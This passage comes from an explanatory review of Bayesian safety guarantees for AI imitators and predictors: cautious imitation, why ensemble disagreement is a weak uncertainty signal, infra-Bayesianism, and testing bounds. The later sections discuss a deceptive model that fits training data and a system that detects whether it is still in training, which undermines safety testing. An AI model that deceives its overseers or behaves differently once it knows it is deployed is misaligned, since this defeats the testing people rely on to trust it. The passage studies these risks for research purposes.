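They propose limiting the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator described in the second section. As long as the truth is among its plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent therefore diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so the same limit applies to both. If the person would never take some action, neither would the agent. But nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently, so no experiment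 has tested this solution.

### Can several networks replace the plausible hypotheses?

The approximation lacks the set of plausible hypotheses that the cautious imitator needs. In an online discussion of the imitator, one researcher suggested training several networks from different random starts, treating them as the most probable hypotheses, and having the imitator ask for help whenever they disagreed. Another researcher objected that networks from the same training process are highly correlated, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

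Sampling would be a problem even without the correlation. In the coin example from the first section, the 0.2 coin has a posterior probability of 3.4% after two heads. Five independent samples from the posterior would include it only 16% of the time, and we would need 87 samples for a 95% chance of including it. If the true hypothesis had a posterior probability of one in a million, we would need about three million networks for the same chance. The cautious imitator avoids this problem because it directly examines all hypotheses down to its threshold, including improbable ones.

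*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that disagreement between networks measures uncertainty. It studies simplified networks in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer learns. When each network has more hidden neurons than there are training examples, the average over infinitely many of them equals a single infinitely wide network. The variance between them is the expected squared difference between a finite network and the infinitely wide one. This variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change with a larger network, which is generally not how much it would change with more data.

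As such networks get wider, they all approach the same function, so their disagreement disappears even on inputs far from any training example. This could be dangerous in a safety system, because an imitator that relied on disagreement would stop asking for help where it had no relevant data. Dern and colleagues cite experiments with full networks that found a similar pattern. The predictions of an ensemble of four image classifiers correlated strongly with those of one classifier four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

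The theorem leaves the question open for ordinary networks, whose hidden layers also learn. Its simplified networks start with their last layer at zero, whereas ordinary networks start with random outputs, which can leave some disagreement between them where there is no data. Disagreement within an ensemble may still be a useful warning, because networks that disagree cannot all be right, but agreement is much weaker evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant regions of the posterior.

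### What to do without a describable prior

If nobody can describe a network's prior, we can use the networks themselves as hypotheses. Suppose we have 16 trained language models and give each a prior weight of 1/16. Each model assigns a probability to every sequence, so we can calculate the mixture exactly. The mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most 4 bits more than that of the best model, by the loss bound from the second section. We don't have to assume anything about where the data come from or how the models learned.

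This guarantee is relative to the best of the 16 models, so it gives no protection against a mistake that they all make. It also covers only prediction, so an agent that acts on the mixture still has the problems described above.

Another option is to allow deliberately incomplete hypotheses. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

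The earlier coin, with heads-probability 0.35, was not in the drawer, and the ordinary mixture eventually settles on the fair coin. If a bet costs 0.40 and pays 1 on heads, the mixture predicts an average gain of 0.10 per flip, but the bet actually loses 0.05 on average. A learner that assumes only that the heads-probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and judges bets by their worst case, declines this one because it could lose 0.20 per flip on average. For this learner, realizability requires only that the true probability lie somewhere in that range, which is much easier to satisfy.

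A learner with very wide sets would be so cautious that it would decline almost every bet. Someone also has to choose the sets, because a trained network's inductive bias doesn't supply them, just as it doesn't supply a prior. This approach therefore weakens the realizability assumption without making the network easier to describe.

A third possibility is to define the posterior first and then build a system to compute it. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2026, in the work whose safety theorem the second section covered. A preliminary stage would convert most text into records that a particular person made a particular claim. It would reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. The predictor could then treat a false claim as evidence about the speaker instead of learning to repeat it. A second network, the Explainer, would generate intermediate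 statements relevant to a question, and the predictor would average over them.

The target depends only on the data and the prior, so Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the predictor closer to it, even without more data. This would make the gap between training and use an optimization problem. But their paper specifies the preliminary stage only as a list of requirements and doesn't present a working system.

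A small average distance from the posterior still permits large errors on rare questions, and questions about unprecedented disasters may be rare in training. Li and Teng's result suggests this further difficulty, although neither paper makes the connection. Bengio and colleagues rely on their separate safety theorem to guard against such errors.

### Do the ideal theorems still guide?

Some researchers think the gap between ideal and real learners makes the theorems nearly irrelevant to neural networks. In the discussion of the cautious imitator, one of them argued that practical training will always use a local search such as SGD, because Bayesian inference takes too much compute. If SGD returns something like the single most probable hypothesis, positive weight on the true hypothesis is no protection, because SGD would instead return a deceptive model that fits the training data equally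 well and is easier to find.

The opposing view is that any effective learning algorithm must learn quickly across some rich class of problems, which already makes it approximately Bayesian in the sense that matters. A researcher who held this view proposed training a predictor that could decline to predict, using artificial environments drawn from a stated prior. If the real world were another draw from that prior, testing would give direct evidence of safety. A million test environments without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about three in a million.

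The sceptic replied that the real world would not be such a draw, because a competitive system needs real data and could tell from it whether it is still in training. Li and Teng's factor C makes this disagreement more precise. If C is 1,000, meaning that situations in use are at most 1,000 times as probable as they were in the tests, the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If situations in use include something the prior excluded, C is infinite and the tests guarantee nothing. Nobody has a convincing way to estimate C for the real world.

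The theorems still help identify what someone would have to measure. Suwandi points out that his results apply to any architecture that meets the conditions on η and on how well training covers the agent's policy, but he stresses that low loss on unrelated text doesn't establish those conditions. Meeting them seems realistic for average prediction on familiar tasks, but the rare histories that matter most to safety require far more accuracy than researchers have demonstrated.

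Warnings may carry over to real networks more easily than guarantees do. A guarantee for a Bayesian agent requires all its assumptions to hold at least approximately. Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitators requires much less, mainly that the predictor assigns enough probability to simple but inhuman behaviour for an agent to exploit. Researchers can test a particular network for that without first describing its prior.
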